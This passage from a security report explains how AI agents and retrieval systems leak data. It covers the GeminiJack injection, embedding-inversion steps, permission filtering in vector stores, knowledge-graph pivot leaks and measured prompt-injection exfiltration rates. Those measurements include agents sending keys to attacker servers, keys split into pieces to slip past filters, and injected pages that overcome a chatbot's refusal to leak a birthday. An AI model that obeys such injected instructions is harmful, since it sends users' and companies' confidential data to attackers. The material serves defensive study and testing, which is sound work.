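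Published descriptions do not make clear how far each employee's permissions limited the search. Infosecurity Magazine writes that Gemini searched "authorized" data, which suggests that it stayed within the employee's access rights. If so, the attack depended on a search much broader than the employee's request, not on missing permissions.

Noma reported the flaw to Google in May or June 2025, depending on the account, and published its findings on 8 December. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had dealt with the vulnerability. According to one assessment in OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred.

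Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related search product, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also completely separated the two products, which no longer share language model workflows or retrieval features, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The separation makes a flaw in one less likely to affect the other, but it does not necessarily restrict what Gemini Enterprise can search.

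Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, says in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google has not disclosed the technical details of the fix. Noma writes in its report that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether Google made the model better at ignoring injections, filtered them out beforehand or restricted the searches that an injection can start. Only restricting the searches would limit the damage from an injection that gets through.

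### Vectors are another copy of the text

Removing a document's text from an index may not be enough if its vectors remain, because an attacker can often reconstruct the text from them using a technique called embedding inversion. A vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers, and some companies treat it as safe to keep when they would not keep the original text.

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 how well this can work. Their method, vec2text, recovered 92 percent of texts exactly in its strongest test, with texts 32 tokens long. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe how it works:

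1. A language model called the inverter makes a first guess at the text from its vector.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced the original vector.
3. A second language model, the corrector, compares the two vectors and rewrites the guess to bring them closer together.
4. The process repeats until the vectors stop getting closer.

The three-number vectors in the earlier salary example are too short to reconstruct text from, because countless texts would produce the same three numbers. Real vectors are much longer, so far fewer plausible texts match each one. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for instance, produces 1,536 numbers for each passage.

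Elaasar and Lopes tested that model, a commercial model from the French company Mistral, and an older open model called GTR-base. They used 800 short texts of each of several kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the original, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | Numbers in each vector | Health-related requests | General requests |
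|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The rates are lower than the 92 percent from 2023, but the tests used different texts and settings, so they do not show that newer embedding models are safer. Many of the inexact reconstructions were also close to the original text. On a similarity scale that goes up to 100, every model averaged above 87 for every kind of ordinary prose.

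A high average similarity score does not rule out important errors. "Ana earns £5,500 a month" and "Ana earns £3,500 a month" are nearly identical, but only one reveals her actual salary. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the method recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. The method did worse on short pieces of code, with similarity scores between 47 and 68. An access key might be even harder to recover, because it is a random string that the surrounding words do not help to predict.

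The health-related texts were chatbot requests that contained words such as "doctor" or "symptom", not medical records. Many may have begun with common phrases, such as a question about the symptoms of a disease, which would make them easier to guess. Passages in a company's index are also usually longer than 80 characters. The figures show that text can be recovered from current commercial vectors, but not how much of a real personnel file an attacker would get.

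The attack does not require unusual resources. Elaasar and Lopes trained their inverter and corrector for text-embedding-3-small in about two and a half days on five GPUs, using 8.8 million public web passages. The attacker also needs the stolen vectors, the name of the embedding model and access to it. Anyone can pay to use a commercial embedding model, so the vectors are the hardest part to obtain.

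Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, from 2025, which uses a text generator that the attacker has already trained on public data. ALGEN needs only a small sample of leaked vectors to learn how to convert the victim's vectors into a form the generator can use. Zero2Text, from 2026, skips the training. A ready-made language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target vector. *Embedding Inference Attack* notes that every method it compares still needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors.

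Even that requirement may not protect a company that keeps its embedding model private. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a method designed for attackers who cannot query the target model or collect many matching texts and vectors. Another method combines several passages retrieved for the same question, so that clues in one can help reconstruct the others. An attacker who steals a whole vector store would have many related passages to combine.

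Simple ways of disguising the vectors can fail. One proposal multiplies them all by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to a standard length. For example, multiplying the salary file's vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) by 5 gives (3, 4, 0). That vector has length 5, so an attacker can divide it by its length to restore the original without knowing the secret number.

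Inversion matters less when the vector store also holds the passages as ordinary text, as many do, because a thief can read them directly. It matters more when a company keeps the text on its own servers but sends the vectors to an outside service, or deletes the text and keeps the vectors. Elaasar and Lopes warn that a company might store only vectors to comply with a policy of keeping as little personal data as possible, even though someone could recover the text from them.

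An agent's reachable set should therefore include the text behind any vectors that its tools can return. Ordinary search tools return passages, but an agent with a terminal or direct access to the database might be able to copy the vectors. An injection could make the agent send them to an attacker, who could then reconstruct the text. A filter that checks outgoing messages for names and salaries would probably miss the vectors, because they are just lists of numbers.

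## How can retrieval be made to respect permissions, and what does that cost?

A search system that respects permissions has to find the passages closest to a question among those the person asking may read. It can apply the permission rule before the similarity search, apply it afterwards, or build a separate index for each role, such as human resources or finance. Any of these can keep a salary file away from a contractor, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such controls commonly reduce speed, search quality or usefulness. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how much of the store each person may read.

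### Filtering before or after the search

A system that filters before the search compares the question only with passages the person may read. In the earlier salary example, the contractor gets the two best permitted passages, the staff handbook and the lab guide. A system that filters after the search finds the two best passages in the whole store, the salary file and the handbook, and then removes the salary file. The contractor gets only the handbook, because the lab guide ranked third.

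Suppose a person is allowed to read a share $p$ of the store, and relevance and permission are unrelated. If the search returns the best $k$ passages and a filter then removes those the person can't read, $kp$ remain on average. For someone allowed to read 5 percent of the store, a search that returns ten passages leaves an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The chance that none remain is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, so most questions would get no passages.

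The table applies this calculation to Maya's company, assuming its index holds 100,000 items:

| Person | Share they may read | Average left from ten matches | Chance that none is left | Matches needed to leave ten on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| A colleague who may read 5,000 items | 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| Maya | 25% | 2.5 | 6% | 40 |
| Ines | 90% | 9 | Almost zero | About 11 |

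The system can fetch more matches to make up for the loss. But fetching 200 would leave Maya's colleague with an average of ten passages, and with fewer than ten about 45 percent of the time. In practice, relevance and permission are also often related. An employee asking about their own project may be able to read most of the matches, while a contractor asking about salaries may be able to read none.

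*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after the search as the easiest method to build and the weakest. The search has already retrieved the forbidden passage, so a single faulty filter is enough to let the model read it. The filter also has to run before the model sees the passages because, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once the text is in its context.

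Either kind of filter should take the person's identity from their signed-in session. If the model supplied the identity in its search request, an injection could make it name somebody else.

### Why filtering slows a search down

The indexes in large vector stores make it difficult to filter before the search, which would otherwise be the obvious choice. Comparing a question with millions of vectors takes too long, so many stores use HNSW, a graph that links each vector to similar ones. A search follows the links towards the question and keeps a list of the best candidates found so far. This is fast, but it can miss some of the closest vectors. The share of the closest vectors that it finds is called recall.

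A search that ignores every forbidden vector may lose the links that lead to permitted ones. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, tested this with ACORN, a method that moves through the graph using only permitted vectors. The basic version's recall was below 40 percent, but a version that gives each vector many more links reached 94 to 97 percent.

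The alternative is to search the whole graph with a longer list of candidates, to allow for those the filter will remove. Han and colleagues estimate the cost of such a search with a formula that they fitted to measurements on one computer:

$$T = 0.0821\,\log_2 N + 0.1159\,\lambda L + 2.311$$

Here $N$ is the number of vectors in the index, $L$ is the normal length of the candidate list, and $\lambda$ is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the person may read. For someone who may read 5 percent of a million vectors, $\lambda$ is 20, and with a normal list of 100 the formula gives about 236. If their 50,000 permitted vectors had their own index, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the result about 15. Filtering makes the search take more than 15 times as much work, almost entirely because of the longer list.

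Users with permission to read only a few items do not need a graph index. In Han and colleagues' tests, comparing the question with every vector was faster than using a graph for groups of up to about 3,000 vectors. Tom's 1,000 items could fall below that limit if they are short, since a long item can take several vectors. The system could then select his items first and search them directly, with no loss of recall.

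### A separate index for each role

If each role has its own index, a search covers only passages that role may read and needs no filter. The drawback is that if 30 roles may read the staff handbook, the system stores its vectors 30 times. For someone with several roles, the system also has to search several indexes, unless the company builds another index for that combination of roles.

*Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs and proposed a compromise. Honeybee starts with one index that holds everything. It then moves roles, one at a time, out of the largest index into a new one, choosing the role that gives the largest gain in speed for the memory it adds. If roles in both indexes need a document, both indexes store it. Honeybee stops splitting when it reaches a memory limit set by the administrator. An index may still serve several roles, so Honeybee also filters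 the results of each search.

The team tested Honeybee on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. They compared it with PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in this setup filters after searching a single index. They tuned every method to a recall of 95 percent for the ten closest matches. Memory in the table is relative to the single index:

| Pattern of permissions | Memory for one index per role | Memory for one index per combination of roles | Honeybee compared with filtering afterwards |
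|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with one role per user | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× memory |
| Random | About 3.5× | About 75× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× memory |
| Two levels of roles, up to three per user | 7× | 134× | Over twice as fast with about 3× memory |
| Two levels of roles, up to nine per user | 7× | 408× | Little to gain |

In the hierarchy, the average user could read about 4 percent of the store, so filtering after the search wasted most of it. In the last row, the average user could read about 28 percent, and filtering afterwards was about as fast as having an index for each role. A company whose staff can open most documents would therefore gain little from splitting its index.

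Honeybee helped more when the search had to return more passages. For 100 matches in the hierarchy, it was 13.5 times as fast as filtering after the search and used 1.24 times the memory. Filtering had to retrieve more than 3,000 candidates to find those 100. This matters for agents that collect a lot of material before answering.

Han and colleagues divide the data more finely with VEDA, which first sorts vectors into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. It then copies some blocks into others, which uses more memory but keeps forbidden vectors out. It merges other blocks to save memory, which puts vectors with different permissions together. A search begins with the blocks that contain only permitted vectors. If those provide close enough matches, the search can skip most of the work in the mixed blocks.

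Tests of VEDA used three collections with 64 to 87 roles each. One index per role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage of a single index. With storage limited to 1.1 times that of a single index, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as Honeybee and 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which chooses its indexes based on past searches. A simpler version, EffVEDA, was nearly as fast and took 2 to 4 seconds to divide a million vectors, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

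The team behind the rival method ran the comparison with Honeybee, using a tight memory limit. Both teams also used artificially generated permissions. A real company's access rules include individual exceptions and forgotten shared folders, which could produce many more small blocks.

Recall also depends on what people ask. Han and colleagues repeated their test with questions that resembled forbidden data more than permitted data. Recall fell to between 90 and 93 percent for Honeybee and for filtering a single index, but stayed at 99 percent or above for VEDA. A company could miss this loss if it tested its search only with questions that departments ask about their own work.

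A single shared index works better for people with very broad access, because the permission filter has little to remove. Han and colleagues send a search to that index when the person's roles cover more than 80 percent of the data. In Maya's company, Ines would use the shared index and Tom would use a smaller one.

These methods mainly improve speed and do not always make retrieval safer. A mixed index in Honeybee or VEDA can leak forbidden passages if the filter fails, whereas a separate finance index holds only what finance staff may read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends complete separation for the most sensitive documents, and filters both before and after the search for the rest.

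### Keeping permissions up to date

Permissions copied into an index go out of date, and correcting them can take a lot of work because each passage has its own copy. Withdrawing one user's access to 500 documents of 20 passages each would require changing 10,000 records.

Labeling passages with roles instead of people's names makes many changes easier. Zhong and colleagues point out that roles tend to stay stable while the people who hold them change often. If passages are labeled "human resources" and the system looks up who belongs to that role when a question comes in, removing someone from the department takes one change. Honeybee also keeps a table of which indexes to search for each user, and can remove a user by deleting their entry.

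Revoking a role's access to a document is harder. In a single graph, removing the document's vectors can break links that other searches depend on, and the system may have to rebuild the whole index. Han and colleagues argue that smaller indexes limit the damage, but they list revoking permissions among the problems they have not yet solved.

Deleting a document may not remove its vectors at once either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study *Ghost Vectors*, which found that vectors marked as deleted stayed in an HNSW index until it was rebuilt. An attacker with access to the store could still reconstruct text from these vectors. An ordinary search would not return them, so someone who tested the deletion only by running queries would think it had worked.

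The other approach is to ask the original system, such as the file server, whether the person may open each match. This check uses the current access-control list, so withdrawing someone's access takes effect immediately. But a system that filters after the search might have to make 200 checks to find ten passages that Maya's colleague may open, and an agent may search dozens of times during one task.

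A system can combine the two by filtering on the copied permissions first, then checking only the ten remaining passages at the source before the model reads them. The second check catches access withdrawn since the last update. If the person has gained access to a document since then, the first filter excludes it and the second check cannot restore it, so the outdated list causes a missing result instead of a leak.

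Checking permission at the source does not stop a system from using text that someone has deleted from a document the user may still open. In the 2024 tests, Copilot kept using such text for a few minutes. To prevent this, the system also has to check whether its copy is older than the current document, or fetch the passage again.

### Putting the access rules into the vectors

Some researchers have tried to make the similarity search itself enforce permissions. In these schemes, a trusted server alters each document's vector using a secret transformation for that document's access policy. When a user asks a question, the server alters the question's vector using the transformation for a policy the user is authorized under. The result is similar to the vectors of documents under that policy and dissimilar to all others.

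One way to do this is to add extra numbers to each vector. In the salary example, suppose documents for human resources get the extra numbers (2, 0), and documents for all staff and contractors get (0, 2). The contractor's question also gets (0, 2). Each vector now has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, and the similarity scores become:

| Passage | Original similarity | New similarity |
|---|---|---|
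| Salary file | 0.96 | 0.96 ÷ 5 = 0.19 |
| Staff handbook | 0.64 | (0.64 + 4) ÷ 5 = 0.93 |
| Lab guide | 0.36 | (0.36 + 4) ÷ 5 = 0.87 |

The salary file drops from first place to last, while the handbook still ranks above the lab guide. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) derives how large the extra number, $M$, has to be. Before division by the squared length, two vectors under the same policy score at least $M^2 - 1$, and two under different policies score at most 1. Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one if $M^2$ is greater than 2.

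Other schemes rotate the vectors, with a different secret rotation for each policy. Nouyep and colleagues tested both kinds, along with a form of encryption that preserves distances and a combination of two methods. Their test collection held 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without protection, every search returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86 percent of the passages returned were forbidden. With any of the schemes, no search returned a forbidden passage. The schemes also found as many relevant permitted passages as a filter applied before the search.

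The schemes were much worse at keeping the vectors secret. The researchers considered a dishonest user who colludes with the company that runs the vector store and obtains some original vectors along with their changed versions. With 200 to 400 such pairs, this user could estimate the secret change well enough to undo it for other documents. The researchers counted an attack as successful if searches with the recovered vectors returned at least 80 percent of the correct top ten results. An attacker could then try to turn the recovered vectors back into text using embedding inversion.

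With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the user could also forge a question that matched documents under a policy they had no right to use. They would have to bypass the trusted server and send the question directly to the vector store. Nouyep and colleagues therefore suggest that the server authenticate each question and change its secret keys periodically.

Even without any pairs, the company that runs the store could learn which documents belonged to the same restricted group. Documents under one policy have similar changes, so a standard clustering algorithm sorted the vectors by policy almost perfectly. The company could not learn what a document said from this sorting.

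The method is also fragile. One published program uses one billion as the extra number, which works with the distance measure its developers intended. When Nouyep and colleagues used the program with cosine similarity, recall fell to 2 percent, because dividing by a billion squared left differences too small for the computer to represent.

Complex permissions would make vectors much longer under the extra-number method. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if each vector gains at least one number for each policy. In Han and colleagues' collections, documents had between 641 and 757 different sets of permitted roles. If each set were its own policy, every vector would need at least 641 more numbers, although the originals had only 128 to 384. An ordinary filter could store the same information as a short label.

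### How a permitted passage can lead to forbidden ones

All these methods protect the similarity search, but some systems then fetch more material using a knowledge graph, which links the people, companies and products named in documents to the passages that mention them. This helps answer questions that draw on several documents. Thornton (2026) showed in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* that this extra step can also undo a correct permission filter.

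Thornton studied systems shared by several tenants, meaning organisations or departments whose data the system should keep apart. In one of his examples, a leak happens as follows:

1. An engineer at a company called Acme asks what its login service depends on.
2. The vector search filters by tenant and returns only Acme's documents.
3. These lead to the name CloudCorp, a supplier that another tenant, Umbrella Security, also uses.
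4. The system looks up CloudCorp in the knowledge graph and follows its links to other passages that mention it.
5. Umbrella's confidential incident reports enter the engineer's context.

Data can leak this way without anyone planting malicious content or asking a suspicious question. The permission filter worked the first time, but the system did not apply it again when it followed the links. Thornton compares this to the confused deputy problem, because the program that follows the links can read the whole graph and does so for a user who is not allowed to.

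He defines retrieval pivot risk as the probability that the context for a question contains at least one item the user may not read:

$$\mathrm{RPR}(u) = \Pr_{q}\big[\,\text{the context for } q \text{ contains an item forbidden to } u\,\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user and $q$ is a question from the test set. The measure treats one forbidden item and twenty as equally bad, so Thornton also counted the forbidden items. He used three collections. The first was 1,000 invented documents from four companies. The second was 50,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with five departments as tenants. The third was 887 sections of annual reports filed by 20 companies with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with four industries as tenants.

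| Collection | Risk with vector search alone | Risk with the knowledge graph | Forbidden items per question | Risk with a check at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented companies | 0 | 0.954 | 16.0 of 110 | 0 |
| Enron emails | 0 | 0.695 | 7.1 of 45 | 0 |
| SEC filings | 0 | 0.085 | 0.4 of 39 | 0 |

The 0.954 is the share of ordinary questions that leaked, 334 out of 350. Thornton also tried planting between 9 and 20 passages to steer the search towards other tenants' data. Every question then leaked, but the number of forbidden items was barely higher than for questions designed to cause leaks without planted text. A better embedding model raised the risk for ordinary questions from 0.954 to 0.994. Thornton attributes this to the model finding more relevant passages, which named more people and companies for the system to follow.

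Every forbidden item was exactly two steps from a permitted passage, one from the passage to a name and another from the name to another tenant's passage. When Thornton limited the system to one step, nothing leaked. A limit of 25 items from the graph also prevented leaks, but with a limit of 50, about 66 percent of the questions caused leaks. Such a limit works only if the system happens to stop before it reaches another tenant's passages.

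Thornton attributes the differences between the collections to how densely shared names connect their tenants. The invented companies shared 40 names, the Enron departments 19 and the industries 13. But when he removed all the names he had deliberately shared between the invented companies, the risk was still 0.93. The software that picks out names had also picked out dates, sums of money and general terms, which connected the tenants too. So a company could not make its graph safe just by removing shared suppliers.

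### What checking every step costs

Thornton's remedy is to check each item that the system reaches through the graph and keep it only if it belongs to the user's tenant and its secrecy level is no higher than the user's clearance. This check removed every measured leak in all three collections. Searches took about 27 milliseconds with or without the check.

The check also removed harmless material. In the invented collection, it cut the context from 110 items to 56, but only 16 of the 54 removed items were forbidden. Most of the other 38 were entries for names such as CloudCorp, which failed the check because they belong to no tenant. The remaining context was still far larger than the 10 items that vector search alone returned, but Thornton did not measure whether the answers got better or worse.

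He proposes a less strict version that he has not tested. Each name would carry a list of the tenants that mention it, and the system could pass through a name if the user's tenant was on the list. It would still check every passage it reached that way. This would keep the useful names, but somebody would have to update the lists whenever documents changed.

The check depends on correct labels. Thornton changed up to 5 percent of the secrecy levels at random and found no leaks, because the system still had the correct tenant recorded for each item. Within a single tenant, however, a restricted file wrongly labelled as public would pass the check. He also warns against letting people choose the labels for documents they upload.

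These figures measure what entered the context, not what anyone stole. Thornton assigned the tenants and secrecy levels himself, and the SEC filings are public, so a "leak" of a filing violates only the experiment's rules. In a smaller test, he checked whether models used the forbidden material in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, repeated names from it fairly often when tested on the invented documents. The models he tested on Enron emails and SEC filings did so much less often. In nearly every case, forbidden facts appeared less often than names.

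An agent can take the same two steps without a knowledge graph. It reads a permitted passage that names CloudCorp, then searches for CloudCorp. If every search applies the tenant filter, that search returns only Acme's documents. If the agent also has a tool that looks up suppliers without the filter, it can reach the forbidden reports through that tool.

### When the user may read the secret

Suppose the filters at Maya's company work, the permissions are current, and the company checks every step through the graph. An attacker emails Ines, the finance director. When she asks her assistant a question about pay, the search can return the attacker's email, because it is in her mailbox, and the salary file, because she has permission to open it. Both pass the permission check and enter the same context, where an injection in the email could make the assistant send the file to the attacker.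 OMNI-LEAK relied on a privileged user in the same way.

Tests of retrieval can easily miss this. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Thornton's measure, retrieval pivot risk, would also miss the theft from Ines. It would be zero even while her assistant sent the salary file to the attacker, because she had permission to read everything in the assistant's context.

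## How much of what an agent can reach leaks in tests?

To measure theft from an agent, researchers have to track which data reaches the attacker. The loss depends on how often an attack succeeds, how much data it takes and how sensitive that data is. Suppose one attack on Maya's company works once in 1,000 attempts and takes all 50,000 customer records, an average of 50 records per attempt. A second attack that works half the time but takes only one lunch invitation would still rank higher by success rate.

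Most tests measure only the success rate, and they count different things as a success.

### Watching the network instead of the answer

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) recorded what an agent sent over the network. The agent automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned, which put the page's title, description and text into its context. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The page contained instructions for the agent to send a secret key, already in its context, to the attacker's server.

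The team placed the instructions in four different parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect, and the instructions told it to send the key either whole or in four pieces. That made 16 combinations, and the team ran each one 30 times, for 480 runs in total. All the runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1 percent. In 95 percent of these, its answer to the user looked harmless, so checking only the answers would have missed the contact. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

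Contacting the server is not the same as delivering the key, though. The averages for the two versions of the instructions show the difference:

| What the page told the agent to do | Agent contacted the server | First request contained secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole key | 99% | 97% |
| Send the key in four pieces | 77% | 26% |

An attacker might split a key because each piece looks like harmless data to a filter that checks one request at a time. But the model then has to keep track of the pieces over several requests, and it often failed. The attacker would need all four pieces to rebuild the key, and the main results do not show how often all four arrived.

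Lan and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the attacker. The agent did not have to search for the key, and its system instructions covered little beyond how to call tools. The test therefore shows how easily a weakly protected agent can leak something it has already read, but not how much the agent would have collected if the attacker had told it to look for more.

### One birthday from ChatGPT

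In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (2025), Alizadeh and colleagues used a benchmark to study leaks of personal data by agents that call tools. In a 2026 study, researchers instead attacked a commercial chatbot from outside, with no access to its system instructions or internal design.

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports two experiments on ChatGPT. In the first, the user asked ChatGPT 5.3 to summarize a web page containing an injection. One kind of injection made it look as if the model had already finished the user's task, and it worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3 percent). Another kind presented the user's request and the start of the page as a worked example, which made the attacker's task look like the real one. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72 percent),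 about 24 times the rate that a test using only the first kind would have found.

The second kind requires the attacker to predict roughly what the user will ask. This is easy when the page is an article people are likely to want summarised, and harder when the agent has an unusual job.

These percentages measure how often the injection took over the chatbot's task. The second experiment, on ChatGPT 5.2, tested whether private data could get out. The researchers used an invented birthday and assumed that the chatbot had it in its memory. The first page sent the chatbot to another page, which contained instructions designed to overcome the chatbot's refusal to leak personal data. The chatbot then opened a web address containing the birthday. The server's log shows the three requests arriving within five seconds, the last with the birthday in plain text.

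Yang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate. The 72 percent figure comes from a different version of ChatGPT and a simpler task, so it does not measure how likely a user's birthday is to leak. One test used a key and the other a birthday, and neither shows whether some kinds of data leak more readily than others.

### How much can repeated questions draw out?

A document store holds far more than one key or birthday. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a store's text an attacker could extract with 200 questions. The attacker here is the person asking the questions, such as a customer using a company's chatbot, so the attack does not need an indirect injection.

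Each question has two parts. One is about a topic chosen so that the search returns passages the attacker has not seen yet. The other tells the model to repeat the retrieved passages. The team tested six published attacks on 14 models with four document collections. The main comparison covered six of the models. A question counted as causing a leak if the answer reproduced more than half of at least one retrieved passage.

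The main score compares the number of different passages that leaked, $U$, with the most that the attacker could have obtained:

$$L = \frac{U}{kN}$$

Here $k$ is the number of passages each search returns, and $N$ is the number of questions, 200. The table shows results for the Enron emails, averaged over three versions of the retrieval system. PoR explores the collection by keyword, while RAG-Thief builds each new question on text already leaked.

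| Model | PoR | RAG-Thief | Best of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 28.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

A company that tested DeepSeek-V3 only with PoR, or GPT-5.1 only with RAG-Thief, might have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. An attacker who could try all six attacks would have obtained at least 64 percent of the possible passages from any of these models.

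The score is close to the product of two simpler rates. With PoR and GPT-5.1, 99.0 percent of the questions caused a leak, and the searches reached 85.7 percent of the possible number of different passages. Their product is 84.8 percent, and the measured score was 83.2 percent. An attack can fail because the model refuses to repeat what it read, or because the questions keep bringing up the same passages.

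These are shares of the passages that 200 questions could fetch, not of the whole store. If each search returned five passages, the attacker could get at most 1,000, and a score of 88.3 percent would mean 883. That is 44 percent of a store with 2,000 passages, but less than 1 percent of one with 100,000. The score also doesn't reflect how sensitive a passage is, so a canteen menu counts as much as a redundancy plan.

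Zhang and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, with a correlation of 0.58. This makes sense when the user is the attacker, because a model that follows the user's instructions is then following the attacker's. The correlation may not hold for indirect injection, where a model that sticks closely to the user's instructions should be harder to hijack.

A hijacked agent might also extract a lot of data in one session, because an injection could tell it to run 200 searches itself. *LeakDojo* did not test this, and the agent would have to follow the attacker's instructions through all 200 searches.

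### What do the newest models' scores measure?

The models in these studies are older than the best ones now available, which resist injections much better. Developers publish their results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. The rate was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

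OpenAI's GPT-6 models differ more from one another. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the company's automated attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the lower figure that OpenAI published for Sol on 7 October. If both figures come from the same tests, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. A company that switched an agent from Astra to Sol could greatly increase its risk without changing any permissions.

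An outside test gives less reassuring results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* has agents carry out long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on those the firm has found in real products. The attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4.3 percent. They succeeded 10.0 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent of the time against Grok 4.5, the worst result.

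Two models have scores from all three kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | 0.21% | 0% |
| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| *FrontierBreach* | 7.6% | 10.0% |

The developers' own tests differ from each other, and the two Gray Swan results may come from different sets of attacks. The *FrontierBreach* results have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so they do not show which of the two models is safer. But for each model, the developer's own tests gave a far lower rate than *FrontierBreach*.

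PromptArmor sells security products, so it benefits when attacks succeed, just as a developer benefits when they fail. Its figures also include ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems, so the 10.0 percent for Fable 5.2 is not a rate of data theft. The figure also does not show how many files an attack took.

A model's score can also depend heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in one coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. A company that uses an agent to operate a desktop would learn little about its risk from the coding result.

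The US standards agency NIST recommends tests that adapt to each new system, because developers can train against attacks they already know. In a contest run by Gray Swan, people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

### Why can a low rate still mean a likely theft?

An attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1 - p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

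$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Suppose an injection works 0.5 percent of the time and an attacker sends 500 emails. Then

$$P = 1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 0.92,$$

or about 92 percent. The rate in this example is realistic for a strong model. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent.

In tests, however, attempts are often far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a Gray Swan test at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the result for one attempt:

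| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula is close for 10 attempts but much too high for 100 or more. A likely reason is that some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard. For example, if half of a company's agents never obey a certain injection and the other half obey it 1 percent of the time, the average rate is 0.5 percent. After 500 attempts on one agent, the chance of success is 0 if the agent is in the first half and 99.3 percent if it is in the second. The average chance is therefore about 50 percent, while the formula gives 92 percent.

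An attacker may do better by emailing 500 different employees once each than by emailing one employee 500 times, because some of the 500 probably have an agent that is easier to hijack. In the imaginary company, if half of the employees have the weaker kind of agent, the attacker's chance of success is again about 92 percent.

The formula can also underestimate the risk because it uses a constant $p$, while an attacker who sees which emails fail can improve the next ones. A company can lower the risk by noticing failed attempts and blocking the sender, but this is harder if each email comes from a new address and resembles normal business.

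Even 63 or 79 percent is a high chance of a successful attack, so the main conclusion does not require the attempts to be exactly independent. A rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make.

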